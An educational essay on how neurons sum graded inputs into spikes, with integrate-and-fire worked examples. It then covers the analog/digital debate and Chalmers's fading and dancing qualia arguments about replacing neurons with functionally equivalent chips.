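# Analog and Digital Summation in Neurons, and Whether a Neuron Can Be Replaced by an Equivalent Circuit

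## How a neuron adds up its inputs, and what it would mean to replace one

Neurons are the cells that carry and combine signals in the nervous system. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching extensions called dendrites, and a single long fibre, the axon, which runs out to other cells. Other neurons contact its dendrites at points called synapses. Activity at a synapse causes a small voltage change in the receiving neuron, and these changes spread towards the base of the axon and add together. If the total reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse (a spike, or action potential) down its axon.

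A neuron therefore receives inputs that vary by degree and produces pulses that either occur or do not. Some people compare these pulses, called spikes, to the ones and zeros of a digital computer and see no obstacle in principle to building a circuit that does a neuron's job. Others point to the underlying graded voltages and doubt that digital hardware could replace them, or that it could support conscious experience if it did. The disagreement bears on a well-known thought experiment in the philosophy of mind, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with equivalent chips and the person's experience supposedly stays the same throughout.

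### From one spike to the next

The cycle can start when a cell receives a neurotransmitter, a chemical released by a neuron. At the junction between nerve and muscle, the transmitter is acetylcholine. *Neuromuscular blockade and opioids* (Bidkar and Narmadha, 2017) describes how two acetylcholine molecules bind to one receptor there, opening a pore through the membrane that lets sodium and calcium ions in and potassium ions out. Synapses between neurons use other transmitters too, but they also work by opening channels. A single channel has discrete states, open or shut (some types can also be partly open), but it switches between them irregularly and can do so at any point in time.

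The ions that pass through shift the voltage across the membrane. *Neuronal Dynamics*, a standard textbook by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, puts the resting voltage at about −65 millivolts (mV), with the inside of the cell negative relative to the outside. An excitatory input makes the voltage less negative, and an inhibitory input makes it more negative. The textbook says a single excitatory input changes the voltage by about 1 mV, while lecture notes from UC San Diego put typical measured values at around 0.5 mV or less. This change is called a graded potential because its size varies with the strength of its cause. Membrane voltage is continuous for practical purposes. It does move in steps, because charge comes in whole ions, but one ion shifts the voltage of an ordinary cell by only something like a billionth of a volt.

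Graded potentials weaken as they travel. Macmillan's *The postsynaptic neuron sums excitatory and inhibitory input* notes that a synapse at the tip of a dendrite therefore has less influence than one close to the base of the axon, where most neurons sum their inputs. A neuron may have a thousand or more synapses but only one axon. Inputs that arrive at different places at about the same time add together, which is called spatial summation. Successive inputs from one synapse also add together if the next arrives before the last has died away, which is called temporal summation.

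When there are few inputs, their total is close to a plain sum. Gerstner and colleagues put the firing threshold 20 to 30 mV above rest and estimate that 20 to 50 input spikes must arrive within a short window to reach it. At the threshold, the voltage stops following this sum because the membrane at the base of the axon is dense with sodium channels that open when the voltage rises. The sodium that enters raises the voltage further, which opens more channels. This produces a pulse of about 100 mV that lasts 1 to 2 milliseconds (ms) and keeps its form as it travels along the axon. A stronger input does not produce a correspondingly bigger pulse.

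It is safer to call spikes "nearly all-or-none" than all-or-none. Spikes from a given cell look much alike, and Gerstner and colleagues conclude from this that only the number and timing of spikes carry information, not their form. But the philosophers Marcus Arvan and Corey Maley, in *Panpsychism and AI Consciousness*, cite more recent work in which the exact form of a spike altered its effect. Although spikes are discrete events, their timing is continuous. A short refractory period follows each spike, during which no input can produce another, but beyond that minimum the gap between two spikes can have any length.

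When the spike reaches the end of the axon, it lets calcium in, and the calcium triggers the release of transmitter. Bernard Katz established at the nerve-muscle junction that this release comes in packets. He started from small voltage blips that appeared at random in the muscle fibre without any stimulation. Stony Brook University's *The Neuromuscular Junction* reports that nearly all of them were about the same size. Katz then lowered the calcium outside the cell to reduce the release and shocked the nerve repeatedly. In the run of eight shocks that UTHealth's *Role of Calcium in Transmitter Release* reproduces, the responses were small and varied widely. A reduced but smooth flow of transmitter should have given small, steady responses. The wide variation fits a nerve ending that releases a few whole packets each time, with the number left partly to chance. Each packet is the content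 of one vesicle, a tiny membrane sac, and holds around 10,000 molecules of acetylcholine by Bidkar and Narmadha's figure. The textbook chapter *Neurotransmitter Release* lists storage in vesicles and triggering by calcium among the features that all chemical synapses share, so the finding applies to chemical synapses in the brain too.

The transmitter crosses the gap, channels open in the next cell, and the cycle begins again. But certain neurons in the retina never fire spikes, and some pairs of neurons have direct electrical connections (gap junctions) that pass voltage without a transmitter.

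### The arithmetic of firing

The simplest standard model of summation and firing is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which Naud and Gerstner trace to work by Louis Lapicque in 1907. The model treats the membrane as a capacitor, which stores charge, alongside a resistor, through which charge leaks away. Let v be the number of millivolts by which the voltage stands above rest. An input current I then splits into a part that leaks out, v/R, and a part that charges the membrane, C dv/dt, where R is the resistance and C the capacitance. Setting I equal to the sum of the two, multiplying through by R and writing τ for the product RC gives

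τ dv/dt = −v + R I

The term −v is the leak. The further the voltage is above rest, the faster it falls back. Without input, v decays exponentially, so a voltage v₀ becomes v₀e^(−t/τ) after a time t. The time constant τ sets how long an input continues to affect the voltage. A very brief input makes v jump immediately by a fixed amount. When v reaches the threshold, the model records a spike and resets v to a lower value. *A review of the integrate-and-fire neuron model* points out that the model does not describe how the voltage changes during the spike. *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, from Neuronal Dynamics, treats spikes as points in time in its derivation.

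As an illustration, suppose a neuron has a resting voltage of −70 mV, a threshold of −50 mV and a time constant of 20 ms, and each input adds 0.5 mV. Its voltage must rise 20 mV for it to fire, which takes forty simultaneous inputs. If only twenty arrive, they raise the voltage by 10 mV, to −60 mV, and this rise then decays as charge leaks out. After 10 ms, the remaining rise is 10 × e^(−0.5), or about 6.1 mV. A second group of simultaneous inputs must then supply the other 13.9 mV, which takes twenty-eight inputs, because twenty-seven would add only 13.5 mV.

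The split volley took 48 inputs, whereas 40 arriving together would have been enough. The eight extra inputs made up for the leak. After 60 ms, less than 0.5 mV of the first volley would be left, and the second would need the full 40 inputs. A small difference in arrival time, a continuous quantity, can also determine whether the neuron spikes. Twenty-eight inputs trigger a spike if they arrive up to about 10.2 ms after the first volley, but at 10.3 ms they fall short by a few hundredths of a millivolt.

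Hutchins, Aune and Jessop, in *Introduction to Neuroscience*, make the same point with a gap of 15 mV between rest and threshold. Sixteen 1 mV inputs cross the gap if they arrive together, but a spike is unlikely if they arrive 1 ms apart. With a 20 ms time constant, the equation gives a peak of only about 11.3 mV for the spaced inputs.

In the model, a constant current drives v towards R I and holds it there, so the neuron never fires if R I is below 20 mV. If R I is 30 mV, the voltage takes about 22 ms to reach threshold; if the neuron then resets to rest and starts over, it fires about 46 times a second. If R I is 40 mV, the voltage reaches threshold in about 14 ms and the neuron fires about 72 times a second. A stronger current makes the neuron fire more often, but the spikes stay the same.

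Real neurons differ from this model. *Neuronal Dynamics* gives a typical time constant closer to 10 ms, which would leave 3.7 mV of the first volley instead of 6.1 mV. The model also assumes that inputs add linearly over space and time, as the Neuromatch course notes acknowledge, but some dendrites combine inputs nonlinearly. The model is still the right place to start, because anyone who claims that a circuit can or cannot replace a neuron needs some account of what the neuron does.

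### Continuous is one thing, analog another

In everyday engineering talk, "analog" means continuous and "digital" means discrete. The philosopher Nelson Goodman built a theory along these lines in 1968. In his theory, a digital scheme has clearly separated marks, while an analog scheme always has room for another mark between any two. David Lewis replied in 1971, in *Analog and Digital*, with machines that the theory misclassifies. One is a computer that represents the number 137 by a resistance of 137 ohms. Its resistor might be a wire with a sliding contact, which allows any resistance, or a switch that adds 1-ohm resistors to the circuit one at a time. Lewis held that the computer is analog in both cases, even though the switch allows only discrete values. His example of a digital scheme was a set of 36 voltages, each of which counts as a 1 or a 0 according to its sign, and which together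 form a binary numeral.

In *Analog Computation and Representation*, Maley (2020) turned this into a more exact definition, now known as the Lewis-Maley account. A representation of a quantity is analog if the amount of some physical property specifies the quantity, and if that amount only rises or only falls as the quantity grows. The definition includes a resolution, which is the smallest difference in the property that counts as a difference in what it represents. The second hand of a ticking clock has a resolution of one second, so half a second can pass without the hand moving, and a slight wobble after a tick doesn't represent a change in time. The clock is still analog because a larger angle represents more time.

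Arvan and Maley use three kinds of car fuel gauge to illustrate the difference between analog and digital. In an older car, a needle swings smoothly from full to empty. In many newer cars, a bar on a screen loses one segment at a time. Both gauges are analog because less fuel means a smaller angle or a shorter bar, though only the needle is continuous. A third gauge displays the number of gallons, such as 6.5. It is digital because the numerals change as the tank empties but do not physically shrink.

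Maley names several other philosophers who still hold that continuity is what makes a representation analog. His best evidence against them is that mid-twentieth-century analog computers contained parts that made a voltage jump from one level to another. Engineers included these parts on purpose, because smooth approximations of a jump let errors build up. This shows that "analog" was used more broadly than the received view allows, though someone could still reserve the word for continuous cases. From here on, "analog" has the Lewis-Maley sense.

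Neurons are not necessarily digital just because spikes are discrete. Neurons in the inner ear fire faster as a sound gets louder, and *Analog Computation in Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* (Maley, 2018) classes firing rates as analog representations whether or not the underlying medium is continuous. For a spike to act as a binary digit, its place in the sequence would have to matter the way the twos place and the fours place matter in a binary numeral, and a firing rate has no such places. The definition applies only to things that already represent something. The membrane voltage is continuous whether or not it represents anything, but it is analog only if its size stands for some other quantity.

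Requiring a neuron's replacement to be continuous is different from requiring it to be analog. Three chips could all run the integrate-and-fire equation but store the voltage v differently. The first stores it as charge on a capacitor, the second as a stack of identical charged units that it switches in and out, and the third as a sixteen-digit binary number. Requiring the replacement to be continuous rules out the second and third chips, while requiring it to be analog rules out only the third.

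### What would count as equivalent

To call a circuit "functionally equivalent" to a neuron, we have to specify which functions must match and how closely. There are at least three standards for this, and a circuit could meet one but fail another.

The most obvious standard compares spikes: given the same history of inputs, the circuit must fire when the neuron would have fired. An exact match is too much to ask, because the neuron itself would not pass. Consider a chip that updates once every millisecond. If the second volley in the worked example arrives at 10.3 ms, the chip logs it at 10 ms and fires, where the equation predicts silence. But the equation's verdict rests on a margin of a few hundredths of a millivolt, and a single synapse that happens to release no packet changes the total by 0.5 mV. A real cell in that position would probably fire on some repeats and stay silent on others.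 The sensible tolerance is therefore the neuron's own variability. The circuit should differ from the cell by no more than the cell differs from itself when the same input comes round again. (How much detail this variability makes irrelevant is a matter of dispute.)

A replacement can also be judged by its effect on neighbouring neurons. This standard allows some errors in spiking, since the surrounding circuit may work equally well if a few spikes come early or go missing. But it is stricter in other ways, because neurons also affect one another through gap junctions, and their synapses change strength with use. A chip that reproduced every spike but had no gap junctions, or whose connections never changed, would still alter the circuit around it.

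The loosest standard is that the whole animal behaves as it did before the replacement. An animal can usually lose one neuron without any visible change, so a chip that did nothing would usually pass this test. The test becomes demanding only when many neurons are replaced, or when the replaced neurons are in a circuit the animal cannot do without. Even then, passing would not show that the replacement works as the original did, because different circuits can produce the same behaviour.

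Much of the apparent disagreement about replacing neurons arises because people use different standards for what counts as a replacement. An engineer who says an implant replaced neurons because it restored an animal's movement and a physiologist who says no chip reproduces a neuron can both be right.

### Two questions

Whether a circuit could be functionally equivalent to a neuron, by a stated standard, is a question for physiology and engineering. It is separate from the question of whether functional equivalence would be enough to preserve conscious experience, and someone can answer yes to one and no to the other.

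Arvan and Maley allow that a digital computer might perfectly replicate the functional behaviour of neurons at the level of its software. But they argue that it would not have coherent experience if a form of panpsychism is true, namely the view that consciousness or its precursors belong to the smallest constituents of matter. In that case, they argue, a brain has to build up its experience by combining physical magnitudes in an analog way, whereas a digital machine only switches voltages on and off, so its experience would be something like static on an old television. The argument implies no difference in the machine's behaviour. The panpsychist premise is contested, and Arvan and Maley present their conclusion as conditional on it.

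People who believe analog processing is essential to consciousness can still disagree about whether computation is sufficient for it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper that classifies objections to machine consciousness, notes that one can think the right computation is sufficient and still deny that any digital system could be conscious, on the grounds that this computation has to be analog. One can also deny that computation is what matters and still accept conscious digital machines, provided their hardware has the right architecture. Someone who objects to digital neurons may therefore mean either that a digital chip would fail to do what the neuron does, or that it would do all of it and something would still be missing.

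Experiments can test the objection that the chip would fail. The objection that something would still be missing even if it worked is much harder to test, because a brain rebuilt from equivalent parts would behave as before, and its owner would say the same things about being conscious.

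## The view that any circuit with the same functional organization will do

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers bases an argument on the difficulty of testing a rebuilt brain for experience. If the patient's words and movements stay the same throughout the operation, anyone who thinks the experience vanished or changed has to say what it was like for the patient as it happened. Chalmers finds none of the possible answers believable. He concludes that a brain's material matters to experience only through the pattern of cause and effect it sustains, so silicon that sustained the same pattern would produce the same experience.

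### Earlier versions of the story

Chalmers credits earlier replacement stories to several writers, including Zenon Pylyshyn, Steven Savitt and Tom Cuda. All three were responding to the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 Searle described a man in a room who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The man's answers make sense to Chinese speakers outside, but he doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, which he thought depended on the causal powers of the brain's own material.

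Some critics asked what would happen if the program copied every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts, Searle replied that the man in the room could copy the firings by opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes laid out like the speaker's neurons. He thought it obvious that nothing there would understand Chinese.

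Pylyshyn (1980), in *The 'causal power' of machines*, used gradual replacement to show where Searle's position leads. Suppose chips replace more and more of your brain cells, each with the same input-output function as the cell it replaces. If Searle is right, you would probably go on speaking exactly as you do now, but at some point you would stop meaning anything by it. Pylyshyn thought this consequence astonishing and counted it against Searle, though the passage can look like his own prediction when quoted alone. He also challenged Searle to say which level of the brain's material mattered, whether cells, proteins or atoms, because he thought someone could simulate any of them in a different material. His subject was how words and thoughts come to be about things, which he kept separate from the question of consciousness.

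Savitt's *Searle's demon and the brain simulator reply* came out in 1982. Cuda (1985) applied the story to conscious states. In his version, homunculi (imaginary little people) replace the neurons of a patient, Fred, one at a time, each using a device that can read and change a neuron's state. Cuda aimed the story at people who agree with Searle that the mind is physical but deny that the right organization is enough for a mind, on the grounds that systems made of things like water pipes would then be conscious.

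In a variant in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surgeons give a man called Otto an artificial neuron, controlled by Searle, to do the work of one that has failed. When other neurons stimulate it, a light goes on in Searle's room, and he works valves and switches as his program directs. A radio link then makes the artificial neuron release transmitter from artificial vesicles. As the disease spreads through Otto's brain, Searle runs more and more of it. Nobody around Otto can tell the difference, but it is unclear whether Otto himself can.

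### What has to stay the same

Chalmers defines a functional organization by a number of components, a set of possible states for each, and rules of dependency. The rules specify how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on inputs from outside, and how the system's outputs depend on those previous states. The definition does not specify what the components are made of.

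Suppose two neurons excite each other, and each has only two states, firing and quiet. Each fires at the next moment if the other is firing now or if an outside input arrives, and the pair's output is the second neuron's state at the previous moment. Two lamps wired through switches could follow the same rules, with "lit" in place of "firing", and would then have the same functional organization.

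But the neurons also have finer functional organizations. We could give each neuron a thousand states, one for each narrow range of membrane voltage, or we could count every ion channel as a component. The lamps would match the neurons on the coarse description but not on the finer ones. "The same functional organization" therefore means little until we specify the level of detail.

Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance is that if a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same functional organization "at a fine enough grain" has experiences of exactly the same quality. He means a grain fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave. Treating the brain as two interacting hemispheres would be too coarse. He expects that a neuron-by-neuron description would be fine enough, and that a coarser one might be. The two systems must also be in corresponding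 states, because a sleeping twin doesn't share a waking twin's experiences.

Having the same functional organization requires more than producing the same behaviour. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, accepts that a giant lookup table might produce the right behaviour without a mind, since it would lack the brain's many interacting parts. Searle objects that functional descriptions apply too easily, because even his wall could count as running a word processor under some interpretation. Chalmers answers that the rules linking each state to the next must also hold for states the system never happens to enter. A system of 1,000 components with ten states each has 10^1000 possible overall states, and every one of them must reliably lead to the right successor. There is no reason to think that a wall meets those conditions.

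### From one chip to a whole brain

The replacement begins with a silicon chip taking the place of one neuron. Tiny transducers convert the electrical signals and chemical ions that reach the chip into a digital signal. The chip computes on this signal, and effectors convert the result back into electrical and chemical outputs. If the chip has the right input-output function, the neighbouring neurons receive what they would have received from the original neuron.

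Next, a chip replaces an adjacent neuron. The two chips don't need to communicate chemically, so the surgeons replace the transducers and effectors between them with an ordinary digital connection. Transmitter no longer crosses a gap there, and no graded potential spreads along a dendrite. This preserves the functional organization at a grain where the components are whole neurons, as long as each chip still responds to the other as the original neurons did, but not at a grain that includes vesicles and ion channels, because those parts have been removed. Chalmers can allow the digital link because he only needs a grain fine enough to determine behaviour.

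The surgeons continue outwards in the same way. The growing patch of silicon contains no biochemistry and has transducers only at its edge, where it meets living tissue. Eventually chips replace every neuron. Chalmers leaves open whether glia, the brain's other main class of cells, do more than support the neurons. If they do, chips replace them too. The finished system, which he calls Robot, still controls a body and reacts to the world as the original person would.

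### Fading qualia

Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a headache hurts. Suppose that Robot has no qualia at all. Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, sets out Chalmers's argument against this as two premises and a conclusion:

1. If absent qualia are possible, then fading qualia are possible.
2. Fading qualia are not possible.
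3. Therefore absent qualia are not possible.

The word "possible" here means possible under the actual laws of nature.

The step from absent to fading qualia relies on the series of operations. If the original person has rich experience and Robot has none, experience must either fade somewhere along the series or stop abruptly. Chalmers finds an abrupt stop very hard to believe. Replacing a single neuron with a chip would then remove a whole field of experience, and switching between the two would turn the patient's experience on and off. It would be arbitrary for experience to stop when 50 percent of the neurons had been replaced, or 25 percent. If the surgeons replaced the neuron bit by bit, the loss would depend on a few molecules.

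One might object that small causes often have large effects. A neuron does something like this when a fraction of a millivolt determines whether it fires. Chalmers replies that in such cases the effect still depends continuously on the cause, however steeply, so there are intermediate values. If experience worked like that, it would pass through intermediate stages, which is the fading qualia case again. An abrupt stop would need a break in the basic laws, and he knows of no other law with such a break.

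The remaining possibility is that experience fades. Chalmers imagines Joe, a patient about halfway through the series, at a basketball game. Joe talks about the players' bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble, and he says his head is throbbing when he feels only a slight twinge. He behaves and reasons as the original person does, so he can't discover the mistake. Joe is conscious and fully rational, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers knows of no actual case like this and thinks we have good reason to doubt that one could occur.

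When people fall asleep, their alertness fades along with their experience, and they don't go on judging that they are wide awake. Some blind patients insist that they can see, but Chalmers thinks they are a poor comparison because the way they form beliefs is impaired, while Joe reasons normally.

In Searle's version, the patient realizes that he is going blind as the silicon spreads. He wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. He knows what he is experiencing but has lost control of what he says. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could be producing the new beliefs, because the remaining neurons are doing what they did before and the chips are doing what the missing neurons did. His reply assumes that a change of belief requires some change in how the system functions, even if behaviour stays the same, and he says that only a very strong kind of dualist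 would deny this. Searle also suggested that the patient might end up paralysed. Chalmers says that in that case the chips have failed to reproduce the brain's organization, so the principle doesn't apply.

Chalmers's argument differs from the old puzzle about the heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap. That puzzle is persuasive because it ignores borderline cases. Chalmers accepts that there would be borderline cases between full experience and none, but he objects to what they would have to be like.

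### Dancing qualia

Even if Robot has experiences, they might differ from the original person's. For example, Robot might see blue where the person sees red. The story about Joe does not rule this out, because patients partway through such a change could still have vivid experiences and see differences wherever they claimed to. Chalmers therefore gives a second argument, which he considers stronger, against this possibility.

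Suppose that the person sees red and Robot, with the same functional organization, sees blue. Ten steps separate them, each replacing a tenth of the brain. Red and blue are too far apart for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other, so at least one step must involve a difference big enough for a single person to notice. The two systems on either side of such a step differ only in that one has neurons where the other has a silicon circuit.

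The first system then gets a copy of that silicon circuit as a backup, with a switch that determines which circuit affects the rest of the brain. Both circuits always receive the same inputs, which keeps their states matched. This matters even for a single neuron, because a backup that started from rest would need more inputs to fire than a neuron still partly depolarized by an earlier volley.

When someone flips the switch, the first system becomes the same as the second in every way that should matter, so its experience should change from red to blue. Flipping the switch back and forth should make the colours "dance". But the functional organization is the same in both positions, so the person carries on with what they were doing, isn't startled and isn't even disposed to remark on anything odd. A rational person looking straight at an apple would fail to notice their experience of it changing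 from red to blue and back. Chalmers thinks this is even less believable than Joe's situation, because the change is sudden and happens while the person is paying attention. The same switch can be used to argue against absent qualia, in which case experience would jump between vivid and faint.

He adds that if such changes could happen, they might be happening to us now. The molecules in our neurons change constantly while the neurons continue to function in the same way. If replacing neurons with silicon could alter experience without our noticing, he sees no principled reason why these smaller physical changes could not. We dismiss this worry because we assume we would notice a large change in our experience, but anyone who accepts dancing qualia has to give up that assumption.

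Chalmers admits that the argument doesn't rule out very mild differences in experience, such as a slightly darker red, that could build up in steps too small to notice. Replacing half the brain at once would make each step larger, but then one could say that flipping the switch creates a new person, who has no earlier colour experience to compare. He replies that colour experience probably depends on a small part of the brain, which surgeons could switch all at once. Changes at the unattended edge of vision could also escape notice. The argument doesn't rule out an effect of speed on qualia either, since surgeons can't simply switch in a circuit that runs at a different speed. It also leaves open whether qualia depend on events in a system's distant past that left no trace in its present structure. Chalmers finds all these possibilities arbitrary, but he doesn't claim to have refuted them.

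### How much Chalmers claims

Chalmers offers the two arguments as reasons to find the principle plausible, and says they don't prove it. Someone can still reject the principle, but the stories show that they would then have to accept either Joe's massive error or an abrupt end to experience. Chalmers says that in principle he could have the switch installed in his own head and report what happened. He already knows he would report a constant red, and he thinks such a report would be hard to dispute seriously. But he would give the same report if his qualia did dance, so it would add little for anyone who doubted the principle.

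The conclusion also concerns only what the laws of nature allow. Chalmers grants that a silicon copy without experience is conceivable and may be logically possible, as a world without relativity is. He claims that in the actual world, the right organization is always accompanied by the experience. This is compatible with the view that experience is something beyond the physical facts, connected to them by its own laws. Chalmers calls his position nonreductive functionalism because it holds that organization determines experience but need not be identical to it.

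Within those limits, the conclusion covers even Searle's water pipes and a scenario of the philosopher Ned Block's in which the population of China is organized to play the part of the neurons in a brain. Many people find it absurd that such systems could be conscious. Chalmers answers that it seems just as odd for a hundred billion neurons to produce consciousness, and they do. He therefore puts little weight on intuitions about strange materials, although his own arguments also rest on a judgment about how plausible it is that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience.

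### Why a simulated hurricane is not wet

Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, among others, have asked why a computer model of a mind should be any more real than a computer model of a hurricane, which doesn't blow down any houses. Chalmers replies that some properties depend only on organization, while others also depend on something else.

His test is whether a property survives every change that preserves the pattern of interaction among a system's parts, such as moving the system, stretching it, or replacing a small part with another that does the same local job. Most properties fail this test. An aeroplane moved to the ground can keep all its internal workings, but it isn't flying. Metal parts could preserve the causal pattern of a digestive system without breaking down any food. A hurricane needs wind and air, so a model without them isn't a hurricane. Pylyshyn had made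 a similar point about Searle's comparison between thought and the production of milk. Milk is a substance defined by its physics and chemistry, he argued, and nobody thinks that the brain secretes meaning.

Other properties do carry over into a simulation. If a computer simulates a machine that sorts a list, the list really gets sorted. Chalmers puts learning, perception and belief in this group, at least as far as the brain contributes to them, because he thinks we define them by what they do. He doesn't think we can define conscious experience that way, so he relies on the dancing qualia argument to place it in the same group. His answer to the hurricane objection is therefore only as strong as that argument. The contrast with flying and digestion shows that the hurricane comparison doesn't settle whether experience carries over, but it doesn't show which group experience belongs to.

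The reply also covers only simulations in which something in the running machine corresponds to each relevant part of the brain and interacts with the rest as that part does. A program that predicted a brain's behaviour from a statistical summary would therefore be excluded.

### The chip that the argument needs

All of this assumes a chip with the right input-output function. Chalmers considers the objection that no silicon device could do even one neuron's job, perhaps because what a neuron does is not computable. He sees little evidence for this, and adds that it wouldn't undermine his principle if it were true. The principle covers only systems that share a brain's functional organization, so it would not apply to silicon if silicon couldn't share it. He also thinks it wouldn't matter if the surgery were impractical, say because a chip was too big to fit. The principle could therefore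 be true even if nobody could ever replace a neuron with a chip.

Chalmers thinks such a chip is possible because the low-level laws of physics appear to be computable, so a computer could in principle simulate what neurons do. He expects noise in the brain to make unlimited precision unnecessary. Critics charge that he has assumed the equivalence he needs. A replacement chip must also do more than calculate what a neuron would do. The first chip in the series has to work among living cells, keep pace with their spikes, and release the right chemicals in the right amounts.

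Chalmers's point about glia applies to anything else that turns out to affect how neurons behave. Any such factor counts as part of the functional organization, so the replacement has to reproduce it. Discovering one would make the chip harder to build but could not refute the principle.

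## The view that neurons compute, but not digitally

The first chip in Chalmers's story converts incoming signals to digital form and calculates with those. Two philosophers, Gualtiero Piccinini and Corey Maley, agree that brains compute but deny that neurons compute digitally, as that chip does. They mean "compute" literally. As Maley points out, an astrophysicist can simulate a star on a computer without supposing that the star computes anything, whereas cognitive scientists say that the brain works by computing. Piccinini thinks neural computation is neither digital nor analog but a third kind, while Maley thinks it is analog. Part of their disagreement is over the word "analog", which Piccinini reserves for continuous signals. Both reject an older view that each spike is a binary digit.

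### From all-or-none to one or zero

The older, digital view began with *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943). Because a neuron either fires or doesn't, the paper treated its firing as a statement that is either true or false. A neuron that needs two simultaneous inputs to fire works like "and", one that needs only a single input works like "or", and an inhibitory input works like "not".

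McCulloch and Pitts made five assumptions. Firing is all-or-none. A fixed number of synapses must be active within a short window to make a neuron fire, regardless of the neuron's previous activity and where on it the synapses lie. The only significant delay is at synapses, and it serves as the unit of time. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents firing. The wiring never changes.

One of their examples is an illusion in which a cold object can feel warm if it touches the skin only for a moment, but feels cold from the start if it stays there. In their network, a "heat" neuron fires if the skin's heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. A "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. A cold touch that lasts one step sets off the heat neuron three steps later and never sets off the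 cold neuron. With a longer touch, the cold neuron fires first.

McCulloch and Pitts proved that every neuron in a network without loops can be described by a formula like this. They also proved that a network can be designed to obey any such formula, provided the formula doesn't make a neuron fire when nothing else has. Piccinini notes in *The Computational Theory of Cognition* that the biophysicist Nicolas Rashevsky and his group, which included Pitts, had already started a mathematical theory of neural networks. McCulloch and Pitts added the idea of making the network digital and connected it with Alan Turing's mathematical theory of computation.

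The two men thought real neurons were more complicated than this, with thresholds that change continuously with electrical and chemical conditions, and that learning alters the network permanently. They claimed that a fictitious network with fixed thresholds and fixed wiring could give the same results, but warned that this formal equivalence was not a factual explanation. They also counted two networks as equivalent if one gave the same results as the other but later. This is a much weaker standard than the spike-by-spike comparison, which a circuit fails if it fires late.

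One of their physiological premises now looks wrong. They thought a neuron could add up its inputs for less than a quarter of a millisecond, and attributed longer summation to the surrounding network. *Neuronal Dynamics* gives a typical time constant of around 10 ms, which means a single neuron goes on adding for far longer than they thought. Its response then depends on exactly when its inputs arrive, which a simple "and" or "or" leaves out.

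### Early doubts

The mathematician John von Neumann used McCulloch and Pitts's notation in 1945, in the first paper on the design of an electronic general-purpose digital computer. Three years later, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture to a conference in Pasadena, he treated the digital neuron only as a working hypothesis. He said that a neuron, examined closely enough, is an analog mechanism. Very weak stimuli produce responses proportional to their strength, and somewhat stronger stimuli below the threshold produce responses that follow more complicated laws but still vary continuously.

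However, he pointed out that relays and vacuum tubes, the switching parts of the computers of his day, also respond continuously under some conditions. In his view, a part counts as all-or-none if it works that way under the conditions in which the larger system normally uses it. He admitted that this requires judging what a part appears to be for, and he saw no way to avoid such judgments.

Even in modern digital circuits, the voltage passes through every intermediate value on its way from "0" to "1", but engineers design the circuits so that only the two end levels matter. A neuron's continuous voltage therefore doesn't show that the neuron isn't digital. Whether it is digital depends on whether other cells respond to anything about a spike besides the fact that it occurred.

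Turing's own opinion shifted over the same years. According to Piccinini's *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*, Turing implied in 1947 that brains are digital computing machines, then wrote in 1948 that they are probably continuous ones. By 1950 he flatly denied that the nervous system is a "discrete-state machine" and compared it to a differential analyzer, a machine that solved equations by integrating continuous quantities.

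In March 1950, the neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard presented a paper, *Some of the Problems Concerning Digital Notions in the Central Nervous System*, at the Macy Conferences, a series of meetings on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). He argued that neural computation is more analog than digital. McCulloch, Pitts and von Neumann were present for the discussion. According to Piccinini, the participants realized that they were using "analog" and "digital" in at least three senses. Some meant continuous and discrete variables. Others meant the two types of computer, which need different parts connected in different ways. A third sense concerned codes, where digital codes use numerals and analog codes use quantities that vary with what they represent. A nervous system could be digital in one sense and analog in another, since spikes are all-or-none while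 firing rates vary with what they represent.

In *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, McCulloch called the nervous system a logical machine "par excellence" and illustrated digital devices with a jug into which someone drops one pebble for each sheaf of grain in a barn. On the Lewis-Maley account the jug is analog, because more sheaves mean more pebbles. A spike count is the same kind of tally, so it is digital by McCulloch's definition and analog by Maley's, although the two would agree on every fact about the spikes.

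Pitts suggested a third possibility at the meeting. He said people had defined digital and analog devices independently, so the two were not logical opposites.

Von Neumann later moved further from the binary reading. He still thought the nervous system looks digital at first sight, but he held that it transmits numbers by the frequency of nearly regular pulses, usually 50 to 200 a second, with stronger stimuli producing higher frequencies. This limits precision to two or three decimal places but makes the signal less vulnerable to small errors. If a neuron signals the number 100 with 100 spikes in one second, losing one spike changes the count to 99. In binary, 100 is 1100100, and losing the first pulse changes the number to 36.

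### The argument for a third kind

Piccinini developed Pitts's suggestion into an argument with the biophysicist Sonya Bahar, and they published it in 2013. As restated by Piccinini, in *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, and in his essay on Turing, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Digital computers work by manipulating strings of digits.
2. Analog computers work mainly by integrating continuous signals.
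3. Neural computation depends on the frequency of spikes or on their fairly exact timing, and neither is a feature of a string of digits.
4. Neural signals consist mostly of separate, all-or-none spikes, so they are not continuous signals either.
5. Neural computation is therefore neither digital nor analog. It is sui generis, or a kind of its own.

Neural processing still counts as computation because Piccinini and Bahar define computation broadly. A system computes if it processes states according to a rule that is sensitive to certain properties of those states, in particular to differences between their parts. The rule is just a mapping from inputs to outputs, and the system doesn't have to contain a written version of it. Piccinini also limits the conclusion to the general case. He allows that some neural signals may be digital or close to it, and says experiments will have to show whether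 any are.

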